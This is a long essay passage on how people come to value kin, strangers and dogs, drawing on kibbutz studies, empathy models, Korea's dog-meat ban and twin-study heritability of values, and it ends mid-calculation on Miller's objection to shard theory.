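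If people use living together as a cue for kinship, unrelated children who grow up together should treat each other as kin, and they seem to. Lieberman and colleagues found that years of living together predicted altruism even towards step- or adoptive siblings, whom people knew to be unrelated. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, a study of families that include children from earlier relationships, found that living together had more influence than shared genes.

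The best-known test comes from the kibbutzim, communal settlements in Israel where children of the same age used to eat, wash and sleep in one house. In the 1970s Joseph Shepher looked at 2,769 married couples and found only 14 in which both partners came from the same group of children, apparently because they had come to feel like siblings. Shor (2015) disputes this in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*. A reanalysis of Shepher's data found that the rate was close to chance, given how many other partners were available. In 60 interviews by Shor and a colleague, more than half of the people recalled attraction to at least one peer, and hardly any recalled aversion. A later survey of 49 people found less attraction among men who had lived with a female peer for longer, but more attraction among women who had lived with a male peer for longer.

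Sexual aversion is therefore weak evidence that the brain treats childhood companions as kin. The evidence on helping is more consistent, and it matters more for a theory of caring. The same survey found that people felt more altruism towards peers they had lived with for longer. This implies that parents, or a kibbutz, can change whom a child will want to help by changing who the child lives with.

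### How another person's feelings could become rewarding

Kin cues suggest whom a child will care about, but caring about someone also means wanting that person to be well. A smile or a hug rewards the child who receives it, but that reward doesn't obviously explain why an adult would worry about a friend's operation in another city. Byrnes tried to explain this kind of concern in a November 2024 essay, using the two-part brain and its small predictors.

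His account starts with crude innate detectors in the steering part, which respond to signs of another person, such as a voice or a face. These detectors train one of the predictors, which eventually fires even when someone only thinks about a friend. Its firing therefore signals that the current thought is about a person.

Another predictor learns to predict a person's own pain. Much of what the brain has learned about burnt hands applies both to one's own hand and to a friend's, so seeing a friend touch a hot pan briefly sets off this predictor too. The steering part then receives a signal for pain and a signal for a person at the same time, and an innate circuit can combine them to produce displeasure at the friend's pain.

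A toy formula shows what the circuit would do:

reward = k × p × f

Here p is 1 when the current thought concerns another person and 0 otherwise, f is the feeling that the predictors register, from −1 for misery to +1 for delight, and k measures how friendly the relationship is. Suppose a friend with k = 0.5 burns a hand and f is −0.6, so the onlooker gets a reward of −0.3. If the onlooker runs cold water over the hand, f returns to 0 and the penalty disappears, which reinforces helping. For a stranger with k = 0.1, the penalty is only −0.06, which a busy person may ignore. For an enemy, k is negative and the same burn gives pleasure, so Byrnes's circuit can produce spite as well as compassion.

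In two essays published in November 2025, he separates the effects of this circuit. He uses "sympathy reward" for pleasure in a friend's happiness and displeasure at the friend's suffering, and "approval reward" for when the other person's feelings are about oneself, as when a teacher is pleased with a pupil. Approval reward would help explain how families pass on values that no innate signal rewards. Someone who feels bad about another's suffering can get relief by helping, which raises f. An unwanted side effect of sympathy is that they can also get relief by not thinking of the sufferer as a person, which lowers p.

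The account has an internal problem. When someone sees a friend get burned, the pain predictor fires but no pain follows in the onlooker's own hand, so ordinary learning should train the predictor to stop firing at other people's burns. To prevent this, the steering part would have to withhold the correction in such cases. Byrnes's model allows this, since the steering part controls the training, but it is an extra assumption.

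There is direct evidence for some of the components. The chick neurons are innate detectors of roughly the right kind, although Kobylkov and Vallortigara do not know where in the brain the neurons' signal originates. In 2025 Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues described cells in the mouse hypothalamus that become active when a mouse is isolated and others that respond when it rejoins its companions, much as separate cells register hunger and fullness. Touch was an important part of what satisfied the mice's need for company. This supports the idea that company is itself an innate reward.

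Evidence also suggests that brains represent one's own pain and another's in a shared way. In 2019 Maria Carrillo, Christian Keysers, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues recorded neurons in the rat's anterior cingulate cortex, a region behind the forehead. Some responded both when a laser hurt the rat and when it watched another rat get a shock. A computer program trained to estimate the strength of the other rat's shocks from these neurons could also estimate the strength of the rat's own pain. When the researchers silenced the region, rats froze less when they saw another rat get shocked, but just as much when they heard a sound they had learned to fear.

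Some evidence from humans supports the change of sign. In 2006 Tania Singer and colleagues had people play a money game with others who played either fairly or unfairly, then scanned them as they watched those players receive painful shocks. When the unfair player was shocked, men showed much less activity in pain-related areas and more in an area associated with reward. Women's pain-related activity fell only slightly when the unfair player was shocked.

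Nobody has found the proposed circuit that would join these parts and turn another's predicted feelings into one's own reward. A rat that freezes when a companion is shocked may only be taking the shock as a warning. The account shows how genes could produce compassion without a built-in concept of a person, as a solution to Turner's puzzle must, but it is still a hypothesis that they produce it this way.

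### Children without a family

Most children have at least one steady carer, so researchers can't learn from ordinary homes how much caring about others depends on having one. In Romania around 2000, thousands of abandoned children lived in institutions where staff worked in shifts and each looked after many children. Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah assessed 136 of these children in Bucharest, aged 6 to 31 months, and randomly assigned half to foster families that the project recruited and supported. The other half stayed in institutional care, though many later left as Romanian policy changed.

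When the children were three and a half, the researchers tested whether they used their carer as a source of comfort after a short separation. About 49% of the foster children had a secure attachment by this measure, compared with 18% of those in ordinary care and 65% of local children who had always lived with their families. Children who joined foster families before age two did better than those who joined later.

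Because children were placed with families at random, the difference between the first two groups must come from the change in care. The study is therefore the best evidence in humans that people can steer a child's attachment by changing the child's environment. But attachment security measures how a child relies on a carer, not whether the child cares about the carer's welfare. A later follow-up came closer to measuring concern for others by looking at callous and unemotional traits, such as indifference to other people's feelings. At about 12, children who had ever lived in an institution scored higher on these traits than those who had not. Among boys, those who had gone to foster care scored lower than those who had stayed, while among girls the assignment made no clear difference.

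Attachment therefore needs something from the environment that nearly every human society has provided. Attachment still counts as reliable, because the institutions were not ordinary environments.

### Helpers, hinderers and psychopaths

A stronger claim is that babies favour kind strangers before anyone has taught them to. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that seemed to be trying to climb a hill. A second shape pushed it up and a third pushed it down. When the babies chose between the second and third shapes, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. If the babies had chosen at random, at least this many would have reached for the helper in only about one in 660,000 such experiments.

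In a 2024 study, Kelsey Lucca and colleagues repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. Of the 567 babies they could include, those who saw the climber chose the helper 49% of the time. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the original result, so something about the procedure probably explains it. Babies in the original study watched live puppets, while those in the later study watched videos, which may mean less to them. But the later study was larger and the researchers fixed its methods and analysis in advance, so it deserves more weight. An early preference for helpful characters is at best fragile, and the evidence is too weak to count it among the innate signals that make people value each other.

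Psychopathy shows that some people in ordinary environments grow up with little concern for others. It is a personality disorder that combines callousness and lack of guilt with traits like impulsiveness and deceit. In 2021 Ana Sanz-García and colleagues combined studies of more than 11,000 adults from the general population and estimated its prevalence at 4.5%. The estimate depends heavily on how psychopathy is measured, and it fell to 1.2% with the interview-based checklist that clinicians regard as the standard. Neither figure is the share of people who care about nobody, since the diagnosis covers several traits and comes in degrees.

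So few exceptions don't threaten the claim that most people come to care about someone, but they may reveal something about the mechanism. In 2013 Harma Meffert, Keysers and colleagues scanned offenders with psychopathy as they watched films of one hand caressing, hitting or rejecting another. Brain areas that are active when a person has such experiences responded less in the offenders than in other people. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference shrank considerably. This suggests psychopaths can represent other people's feelings but don't do so spontaneously. In the toy formula, their f would usually stay near zero unless they had a reason to attend to the other person's feelings. But brain activity during an instructed task doesn't show that the offenders would care about the feelings they represented.

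### Outsiders

Cruelty to outsiders is far more common than psychopathy, and ordinary people take part in it. In Rwanda in 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority organised the killing of more than half a million people, mostly Tutsi, in about a hundred days. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that 175,000 to 210,000 people took part, many of them farmers who killed in their own districts. Psychopaths could have made up only a small fraction of them. Lee Ann Fujii, who interviewed participants, found men who had joined the killing and also protected a Tutsi friend. They still cared about particular Tutsi, but their concern did not extend to Tutsi as a group.

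At least in rats, genes provide a tendency to help others, and experience can change which others get help. In 2014 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Peggy Mason and colleagues gave rats the chance to free another rat from a narrow tube. White rats released strangers of their own strain but usually left black-hooded strangers trapped. After living with one black-hooded rat for two weeks, they released black-hooded strangers too. White rats raised from birth among black-hooded rats helped black-hooded strangers but not strangers of their own strain.

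Norms can extend people's concern to strangers they will never meet. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and colleagues asked people in 15 populations, including hunter-gatherers in Tanzania and townspeople in Missouri, to divide about a day's pay with an anonymous member of their own community. The average gift ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly half, and it was larger where people bought more of their food rather than growing or hunting it. The researchers took this to mean that people who regularly deal with strangers in markets tend to have norms of fairness towards them. People may have given more to follow a rule than out of concern, but the variation would be hard to explain if concern for strangers simply followed from being human.

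As with dogs and dishes, how predictable this value is depends on how broadly one describes it. Nearly everyone who grows up with steady carers comes to care about a few familiar people. The visitor with her list of newborn reflexes could probably have predicted at least the attachment, since the same people provide touch, comfort and relief, but she would have had to guess whether it would grow into concern for their welfare. Parents and institutions can partly determine who the familiar people are. How much people care about someone of another village, religion or nation depends far more on upbringing, current norms and whether anyone has taught them to see that person as an enemy. The visitor could not have predicted from a list of innate rewards how far a given society's concern would extend.

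## Dogs: affection that varies with culture

Valuing food and relatives had obvious evolutionary advantages, but a dog doesn't feed its owner's children or share their genes. Although a good hunting dog may have helped those children survive, the psychologist Herzog (2014), in *Biology, Culture, and the Origins of Pet-Keeping*, knew of no evidence that people attached to animals leave more descendants. If genes help people love dogs, they probably do so through responses that evolved for other purposes.

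### Borrowed responses

One candidate is the response to babies. Adults find babies' large eyes, round heads and soft features appealing. In 2009 Melanie Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of babies to exaggerate or reduce these features, and showed them to 16 childless women in a brain scanner. The more babyish faces produced more activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. Puppies and some adult dogs have similar features. Bridget Waller and colleagues filmed dogs in animal shelters and found that people were quicker to adopt the ones that often raised their inner eyebrows, which makes the eyes look bigger.

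According to Herzog, the psychologist John Archer thinks pet-keeping is a misfiring of parental urges, and compares owners to birds that raise a cowbird's chick as their own. Gillet and Kubinyi, in a review summarised by the National Canine Research Council, say that dogs resemble young children in their dependency and emotional responsiveness as well as their looks. Lambs also look babyish, but many people who find them adorable eat lamb.

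People also seem ready to pay attention to animals. In 2011 Florian Mormann, Christof Koch and colleagues reported recordings from 489 cells in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, in 41 patients who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons. Cells in the right amygdala responded more to pictures of animals than to pictures of people, landmarks or objects, and they responded similarly to cute and threatening animals. This response could help a child form the concept "dog" early and have it in mind when something pleasant happens, but it can't explain why the child comes to like dogs rather than fear them.

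The pleasant events may come from the dog itself. It greets the child, leans on her and follows her around, and so provides many of the signals that attach children to people. In 2015 Miho Nagasawa and colleagues reported that owners whose dogs gazed at them for longer had a larger rise in oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. The group of long-gazing dogs was small, and other researchers have suggested the effect may be limited to women.

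Stronger evidence comes from monkeys, which have no custom of keeping pets. In a 1974 experiment that Herzog describes, Mason and Kenny housed young rhesus monkeys with adult dogs. The monkeys showed signs of attachment within hours. Months later, when each could choose between its own dog, an unfamiliar dog and another monkey, nearly all chose their own dog. So a primate's attachment system can bond it to a dog if the two live together.

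Wild primates almost never adopt animals of another species. Herzog found one report of free-living monkeys doing so, a group of capuchins in Brazil that carried and fed an infant marmoset for over a year, and even they received food from people. Chimpanzees sometimes catch small animals and play with them, but so roughly that the animals die. People can become attached to an animal only if it stays alive and close by for long enough, and custom usually ensures that it does.

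Dogs have also changed to suit people. They have lived with humans for at least 14,000 years, and those that people fed and tolerated left more offspring. In 2019 Juliane Kaminski and colleagues compared the facial muscles of dogs and wolves. The dogs all had a well-developed muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, while the wolves mostly had a few scattered fibres in its place.

This history complicates Turner's five-step argument, which uses dogs as an example of real objects that learning reliably makes people value. Earlier generations shaped dogs to set off people's innate responses, so a child's affection for dogs is weaker evidence that learning could attach value to any object someone might choose, such as a diamond.

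### How other societies treat dogs

To see how common affection for dogs is, Gray and Young (2011), in *Human-Pet Dynamics in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of anthropologists' descriptions of societies. They took a probability sample of 60 societies and coded what the descriptions recorded about feeding, sleeping places, play, killing and abuse. Herzog gives their counts for dogs:

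| What the descriptions recorded | Societies | Share of the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| People lived with dogs | 53 | 88% |
| People considered dogs pets | 22 | 37% |
| People fed dogs adequately and let them indoors | 7 | 12% |
| People played with dogs | 3 | 5% |
| People regularly beat dogs | 13 | 22% |
| People sometimes killed dogs intentionally | 11 | 18% |

Even in the 22 societies where dogs were pets, people kept them mainly for work such as hunting, guarding and herding. Herzog doesn't say how many societies ate dogs or thought them unclean, though both are well documented. One society can also combine several attitudes. Among the Rwala Bedouin, for example, every household had a watchdog and the women fed it, but people considered dogs unclean and kept them away from the cooking pots.

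A team of anthropologists later took a larger sample from the same archive. They read 15,547 paragraphs that mentioned dogs and coded about 8,000 of them. They scored 844 ethnographers' accounts of 144 societies on how useful dogs and people were to each other and on how far people treated dogs as persons. The personhood scale had 11 items, including naming dogs, mourning them and letting them into the house.

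Dogs scored higher on all three scales in colder places and lower where people depended more on livestock. Dogs and people were also more useful to each other in societies that hunted more and farmed less. More disease went with better treatment of dogs up to a point, and with worse treatment beyond it.

The largest difference was associated with dogs' bonds with women. Accounts that described dogs as close to women had an expected personhood score about 3.2 times that of accounts that mentioned neither bond (b = 1.16), compared with about 1.6 times for accounts that described dogs as close to men (b = 0.49). The model predicts the logarithm of the score, so a coefficient b multiplies the expected score by eᵇ. Women may have done more to bring dogs into the family, but part of the difference may come from the observers, since an ethnographer who noticed women nursing puppies was probably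 also more likely to notice names and burials.

The same analysis suggests that Gray and Young's counts are too low. Dogs tended to score higher in longer accounts, presumably because short ones left out everyday kindness. Even if ethnographers mentioned play with dogs in only one of every five societies where it occurred, the three recorded cases would imply 15, only a quarter of the sample.

### Fashions in pets

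Herzog argues that culture is the main reason people keep pets, because the practice varies between societies. The Kiembu of Kenya keep dogs to drive off animals and strangers, but never let them indoors or play with them, and their language has no word for "pet". Peoples of the Amazon commonly raise captured wild animals, and different groups favour sloths, capybaras or coatis. Jared Diamond very rarely saw this practice in New Guinea, where people often treated captured animals with indifference or cruelty.

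Herzog's best data are on fashions in dog breeds. The American Kennel Club gave him records that eventually covered 52 million puppies. New registrations of Irish setters rose from 2,526 in 1961 to 61,549 in 1974, then fell to 7% of that peak over the next ten years. He and his colleagues found that most changes in popularity fit a model in which buyers copy other buyers at random. Under this model, a forecaster can predict that a few breeds will be far more popular than the rest, but not which ones.

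These fashions show that a taste for setters is arbitrary, but they are weak evidence that affection for dogs is too, since a family that replaces its setter with a spaniel still likes dogs. The differences between societies are better evidence for Herzog's view, but they don't rule out an innate contribution. The laboratory monkeys that learned to fear snakes needed both a frightened companion and a bias towards snakes, and affection for dogs could likewise depend on both custom and an innate bias. Herzog accepts that people have such innate tendencies. He borrows a comparison with cheesecake, which only some cultures make but which people enjoy because of an evolved liking for sugar and fat.

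### South Korea stops eating dogs

Comparisons between societies don't rule out genetic differences between their members. South Korea is a cleaner test because attitudes there changed within a few decades. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *As dog meat ban nears in Korea, canines still require rescue* (2026), dogs and chickens were the main sources of meat under the Joseon dynasty, when people needed cattle for ploughing. Dog stew became a traditional dish for the hottest days of summer.

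In a survey of 1,502 adults published in *Korean′s Recognition on Edibility of Dog Meat* (2000), 83% had eaten dog. Men most often said they had gone along with others to a restaurant, and women that they had joined family members who ate it at home. *Dog Meat Foods in Korea* (1999) reports that Koreans had about 820,000 pet dogs in 1998 and raised just over a million dogs for food.

Eating dog later became less popular in South Korea. Between 2015 and 2022, approval of the practice fell from 37% to 17%, and the share of people who had eaten dog in the past year fell from 27% to 8%, according to Gallup Korea polls reported in Blue Roof Politics' *Dog Meat Falls Out of Favor* (2022).

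Most of this decline must have come from people who stopped eating dog, because it was too fast for genetic change and too large to be explained by the deaths of older dog eaters. About 300,000 people a year died in South Korea, or roughly 2.1 million over the seven years, out of some 42 million adults. Even if all of them had eaten dog and no young adults had started, the share would have fallen only from 27% to about 22%.

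Support for a ban grew as well. In a 2018 poll reported in Aju News' *Majority of S. Koreans found to oppose ban on dog meat*, 39.7% were in favour. Humane World for Animals (2020), a campaign group, reported that support had risen from 34.7% in 2017 to 58.6% in 2020. By early 2024 it had reached 82.3% in a survey by Aware, another animal welfare group, according to Daum's *9 out 10 S. Koreans say they won't eat dog meat*. The upward trend is much clearer than the exact level in any year. For 2022, Aware found 72.8% support, but a survey commissioned by Humane Society International found 56%.

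South Korea's National Assembly voted unanimously in January 2024 to outlaw breeding, slaughtering and selling dogs for food. The full ban takes effect on 7 February 2027, with prison terms of up to three years for slaughter, though the law does not punish people for eating dog. By 21 September 2026, only 198 of 1,537 registered farms were still open (Ko, 2026, *87% of dog meat farms closed ahead of February ban*). They held about 7,600 dogs, down from 468,000 on all farms two years earlier. A Straits Times reporter who visited a once-famous dog meat market last August found that the few customers still ordering the stew were mostly elderly (*In South Korea, some savour last season of legal dog meat*, 2026).

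Owning a pet seems to explain little of this change in attitude. In Aware's survey, 94.7% of pet owners said they would not eat dog, as did 92.7% of people without pets. People without pets seem to have picked up the new attitude from those around them, as they had once picked up the habit of eating dog. That habit also depended on social pressure. In the Humane Society International survey, 54% of people in their twenties who had eaten dog in the past year said they felt pressured to do so by fathers, senior colleagues or similar figures.

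However, people can refuse to eat an animal without caring about it. Many find the idea of eating rats repulsive but don't care about rats' welfare. Asked why they would not eat dog, 53.5% of people in Aware's survey said they found it emotionally repulsive, while 18.4% objected to the cruelty of breeding and butchering.

Campaigners wanted this change and got it, which is some evidence that attitudes to dogs can be changed deliberately. But the country was also modernising, which helped them. Korea JoongAng Daily dates the shift in dogs' status, from livestock to family members, particularly to the years after the 1988 Seoul Olympics. More than a quarter of households now keep a companion animal. Nobody knows how much would have changed without the campaign, or whether it would have worked in 1970.

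### Who reliably cares about dogs

The broadest claim, that humans care about dogs whether or not they have lived with them, is false of many societies in the archive. It is closer to the truth if we count people instead of societies, because a survey of ethnographies counts a band of hunters and a country of 300 million as one society each. Herzog cites an estimate that about half of all households worldwide include an animal. If that is right, pet-keeping is common today, but it is still not a constant of human development, since ordinary families in Britain and the United States took it up only in the last two centuries.

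The narrowest claim, that a child who grows up with a particular dog will love it, also needs a condition. Kiembu children grow up around dogs without treating them as companions. Affection probably develops reliably in children whose families let the dog indoors, feed it and play with it, though a Swedish twin study suggests that genes influence who goes on to own a dog. The intermediate claim, that love for one dog spreads to dogs in general, has the least support. A Korean family in 1998 could be fond of its pet and still eat stew made from a farmed dog.

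Given a newborn's innate responses and a description of a household with an indoor dog, the visitor from the first section might well predict that the child would become attached to the dog. It looks babyish, moves, responds to the child and provides warm contact, so it ought to be a likelier object of attachment than the sofa or the stove. She could be more confident if she learned that people had been selecting dogs for thousands of years.

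But her forecast depends heavily on what she knows about the household. Someone there has already decided to keep a dog indoors, and probably tells the child to be gentle with it. If the visitor had only the human genome, a map and a list of local animals, she would have to guess whether people would keep pets at all. In the Amazon she might have to guess whether they would keep a sloth or a capybara. A complete genetic description of Koreans would have been equally accurate in 2000 and in 2024, so she could not have learned from it which attitude toward dogs to expect.

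### What dog lovers want for dogs

Even when a dog sleeps on its owner's bed, it is hard to say exactly what the owner values. It could be this dog's happiness, its company, its looks, or dogs in general. These values seldom conflict in daily life, since a walk serves nearly all of them. Breeding brings them into conflict because it lets people decide what dogs will be like.

Pugs and bulldogs have such short muzzles that many of them struggle to breathe. In 2012 Rowena Packer and colleagues asked owners at a veterinary hospital about dogs with clear signs of this disorder, and 58% of them said their dog had no breathing problem. Some apparently thought that snorting and gasping were normal for the breed. Herzog and his colleagues found that breeds prone to more genetic disorders tended to be more popular, with a correlation of 0.58. This gives no sign that buyers avoided unhealthy breeds,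 though it doesn't mean they preferred sick dogs. Vets may have found more disorders in common breeds because they saw more of those dogs, or the rush to breed fashionable dogs may have caused inbreeding.

Owners also neuter their dogs, including most pet dogs in the United States. Many would say this prevents unwanted puppies that would end up in shelters. That reason concerns the welfare of dogs, but it leaves out whatever urge the individual dog has to mate.

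People who care about dogs often don't extend that concern to other species, and sometimes not even to all dogs. A writer for National Geographic who counts her dog as family also eats meat, and says her choices are full of contradictions. The South Korean public overwhelmingly backed the ban, but as the farms closed, about 97% of their dogs were "shipped out", which Korea JoongAng Daily explains as sale for slaughter or distribution. People adopted only 623 out of nearly 394,000. Property law and restrictions on large mixed breeds were part of the reason, along with a stigma attached to farm dogs.

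None of this shows that dog lovers are insincere. An owner can care a great deal about a dog's welfare and still make choices that harm dogs, if she cares about something else as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that welfare makes up 60% of her judgment of a dog and looks make up 40%. A healthy dog with a long muzzle scores 8 for welfare and 4 for looks, and a flat-faced dog scores 5 and 9:

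long muzzle: 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4

flat face: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6

She buys the flat-faced dog, although welfare matters more to her. If she could design dogs from scratch, she could have one that scores 20 for looks and 2 for welfare. Its total would be 9.2, and she would choose it if she followed the same rule. More power could also remove the conflict, by letting her design a dog that scores 20 for looks and 10 for welfare, with a total of 14. If that design is possible and she finds it, dogs would benefit greatly from her power.

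Many dog owners would refuse to let a dog suffer beyond some point, however it looked, and few want any quality of a dog pushed to the extreme. People can also correct themselves once they notice they are causing harm, as the Netherlands did when it restricted breeding dogs with very short muzzles. These limits matter more as people gain power, and we can't tell whether someone has them just from knowing that she loves dogs.

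The things she gives no weight to fare worse. If the dog's urge to mate or roam doesn't matter to her at all, she will remove it whenever that is slightly more convenient. Today she can do this only crudely, with surgery and a fence. With enough power, she could design dogs that never want to leave the sofa, and she would sincerely believe she had made them happy.

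## What twin studies and value surveys show about differences between people

Two sisters may grow up with the same family dog, yet one keeps dogs all her life while the other never wants one. Researchers usually study twins to estimate a trait's heritability, the share of the differences in that trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences between people.

### How the twin method works

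Identical twins have almost exactly the same DNA, while non-identical twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds usually grow up together in one home, so if identical twins are more alike than non-identical twins, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes.

To put a number on this, they split the differences between people into three parts that add up to 1. These are h² for heritability, c² for the environment that twins share, and e² for everything that makes twins differ, from illnesses to careless answers on a questionnaire. Identical (monozygotic, or MZ) twins share all of h² and c². Non-identical (dizygotic, or DZ) twins share c² and half of h². The correlations within pairs should therefore be

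r_MZ = h² + c²

r_DZ = ½h² + c²

Subtracting one from the other leaves ½h², and doubling that gives a formula that takes its name from the geneticist Douglas Falconer:

h² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)

The formula assumes that the two kinds of twins have equally similar environments. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike, the formula counts the effect as genetic. It also assumes that the effects of gene variants simply add up. If particular combinations matter, identical twins share all of them and non-identical twins share few, so the estimate is too high. It also assumes that couples don't pair up by the trait. If dog lovers marry dog lovers, their non-identical twins share more than half of the relevant variants, and the estimate is too low.

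### Dog owners in Sweden

*Evidence of large genetic influences on dog ownership* (Fall, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues, 2019) matched the Swedish Twin Registry with the country's two dog registers. The study covered 85,542 twins born between 1926 and 1996, including 35,035 complete pairs. About 10% of the twins had registered a dog between 2001 and 2016. When one identical twin sister owned a dog, the other did too in 40% of cases, compared with 25% for non-identical twin sisters. Among brothers, the figures were 29% for identical twins and 18% for non-identical twins.

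Since people either own a dog or don't, the researchers assumed an underlying inclination that varies smoothly, with everyone above some threshold getting a dog. The estimated correlations for this inclination were 0.58 for identical and 0.35 for non-identical sisters, and 0.52 and 0.30 for brothers. Falconer's formula gives

women: 2(0.58 − 0.35) = 0.46

men: 2(0.52 − 0.30) = 0.44

That leaves 0.12 for the shared environment of women and 0.08 for that of men. The published heritabilities are higher, at 57% for women and 51% for men. Fall and colleagues fitted a fuller statistical model and left out shared environment because the model worked about as well without it, which meant attributing all the resemblance to genes. With shared environment included, the estimates were 50% and 48%. Upbringing seemed to matter in early adulthood, but its estimated contribution fell to zero by about age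 50.

These figures count people as dog owners only if a dog is registered in their name. A woman whose husband registered the family dog counted as a non-owner, as did someone who loves dogs but doesn't have one because of an allergy. Genes that affect allergies could raise the heritability of dog ownership without affecting how anyone feels about dogs.

### Values, politics and religion

In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined nearly all the twin studies of the previous fifty years, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs, many counted in several studies. Average heritability was 49%, and shared environment accounted for about 17% of the variation between people.

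Heritability estimates for personal values fall in a similar range, but they are rough. Schermer, Feather and colleagues (2008), in *Phenotypic, genetic and environmental properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, gave 690 Australian twins a questionnaire on ten broad values. Estimated heritability ranged from 0% for achievement to 38% for conformity. Only 271 pairs were known to be identical or fraternal, so the margins of error were wide. The estimate for power, for example, was 11%, but the data were compatible with anything from 0% to 39%.

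Falconer's formula gives impossible results for their conformity figures. The correlation was 0.44 for identical twins and 0.00 for non-identical twins, which gives a heritability of 0.88 and a shared-environment share of −0.44. Heritability can't exceed the correlation between identical twins, and a share of the variation can't be negative. Either chance distorted the correlations or the genetic effects aren't simply additive.

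*Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of the published twin studies of values, reports statistically significant heritability estimates from 24.5% to 85.7%. This range probably overstates how heritable values are, because an estimate from a small study reaches significance only if it is large. An Australian study estimated that the view that everyone's welfare counts equally is 58% heritable, according to PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*.

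Heritability estimates for religion depend on what researchers ask. Schermer and colleagues cite one study that found heritabilities of 41% to 52% for religious interests, attitudes and values, and another that found only 17% for a group of religious values, where shared environment also mattered. In politics, a 2005 study of thousands of American twins by John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing found a heritability of 43% for a general index of conservatism but only 14% for party loyalty. Shared environment accounted for 41% of the differences in party loyalty. The twins seem to have picked up their party at home much more than their general outlook.

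Children resemble their parents in values too. In *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016) examined why, using data from 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 and most of their parents. They concluded that the resemblance was mainly genetic and found no evidence that parents influenced their children's values in other ways. The largest share of the differences in values came from environments that family members don't share.

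Such conclusions depend on the model. Sasha Gusev points out in *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* that if culture passes from parents to children in the same proportions as genes, some family models can't separate the two without data on adopted or fostered children. Even a correct model would show only that the differences between ordinary parents have little effect. Nearly all parents feed and comfort their children, so twin studies can't detect what that care contributes.

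### What DNA can predict

Researchers can also look for the genetic differences directly. In *The genetic architecture of dog ownership*, Gong, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) compared millions of common DNA variants in 97,552 people and found none reliably linked to having a dog. Together, the common variants accounted for about 12% of the differences in dog ownership among the Swedish twins in the study. When the researchers added people from Sweden, Norway and England, the figure fell to 1.8%. Among about 960,000 customers of the testing company 23andMe, it was 3.1%.

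Part of the gap between these figures and the twin estimates comes from different definitions of dog ownership. The Swedish registers record who is responsible for the dog, whereas Norwegian respondents reported whether there was a dog in the home, which can depend on a spouse. Rare genetic variants, which the study could hardly detect, may also contribute. But Gong and colleagues say the twin method may have overestimated heritability. The true figure is probably well below 57%, though it is unlikely to be zero, because the identical twins were so much more alike than the fraternal twins.

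Work on other traits suggests that both explanations are partly right. In 2025 Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues used the complete genomes of 347,630 people in Britain to study 34 traits. On average, common and rare variants together accounted for about 88% of the heritability that the researchers estimated from relatives, so for many traits the "missing" genetic influence can be found in the DNA.

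Comparisons within families suggest the opposite for some social traits. Chance determines which of a parent's genetic variants each child inherits, so genetic differences between siblings aren't tied to differences in family wealth or customs. In 2022 Laurence Howe and colleagues compared siblings and found that the apparent effects of variants on educational attainment shrank by about half, while those on height shrank by only about a tenth. Political and religious values may be more like education in this respect, since parents pass on both their genes and their customs. Nobody seems to have run a comparison of this size on personal values.

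Researchers predict a trait in one person by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score. *The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) found that a score for neuroticism was associated with people's value priorities, but an association in a group can be far too weak to predict much about an individual. Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues (2019) used data from over a million people to study willingness to take risks, which is close to a value. Their score explained about 1.6% of the differences between people in this willingness.

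A short calculation shows what that is worth. Suppose someone guesses that everybody with an above-average score is also above average in the trait. If both follow a bell curve and correlate at r, the proportion of correct guesses is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

A score that explains 1.6% of the differences has r = √0.016 ≈ 0.13, so 54% of the guesses would be right, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A score that captured all the genetic differences in a trait with a heritability of 50% would have r ≈ 0.71, and 75% of the guesses would be right.

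### Miller's objection to shard theory

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller used findings from twin studies to argue against shard theory. Nearly every measurable psychological trait is partly heritable, including abstract political and moral values, and family environment often accounts for little of the difference between people. As Miller read shard theory, genes supply only a few crude rewards, presumably the same in everyone, and experience builds the rest, so differences in adult values should come mostly from family and culture.

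Miller added that the heritability of many traits rises as people grow up. In one review, the heritability of intelligence rose from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He argued that heritability should fall with age if genes set up the reward system before birth and experience then took over. He also cited brain scans showing genetic influence throughout the cortex, which shard theory describes as mostly random at the start.

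Turner had already answered a similar objection from another reader by pointing out that mathematical ability is heritable too. He thought it probably isn't written into the genome, since the ancestors of modern humans did no algebra. Genes might instead adjust how fast certain parts of the brain learn, or how their neurons first connect. Pope's rough guess was that genes explain about half of the differences between people in any trait, including values. In his view, shard theory describes how genes influence people, given that genes can't easily locate a learned concept, and doesn't predict a particular level of heritability.

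Other commenters suggested ways genes could act indirectly. One suggested that playing basketball is heritable, perhaps mostly because height is. Byrnes thought we should expect heritability to rise with age if people differ in their innate rewards. Someone with an innate leaning towards authoritarian ideas may never hear any in a sheltered childhood. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, and may adopt the ideas that suit her. He also said the brain scans don't contradict his view, because the cortex's large-scale wiring is innate and only the fine connections start out random.

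The temporal-difference rule can show that Byrnes's argument works. Suppose that genes set only the reward r that a child gets from contact with a dog, and that the family's attitude sets the value V₀ that dogs have for the child at the start. With a learning rate of 0.5, every visit moves the dog's value halfway towards r. After n visits it is

V = (1 − 0.5ⁿ)r + 0.5ⁿV₀

If r and V₀ vary equally between children and independently of each other, the heritability of V is

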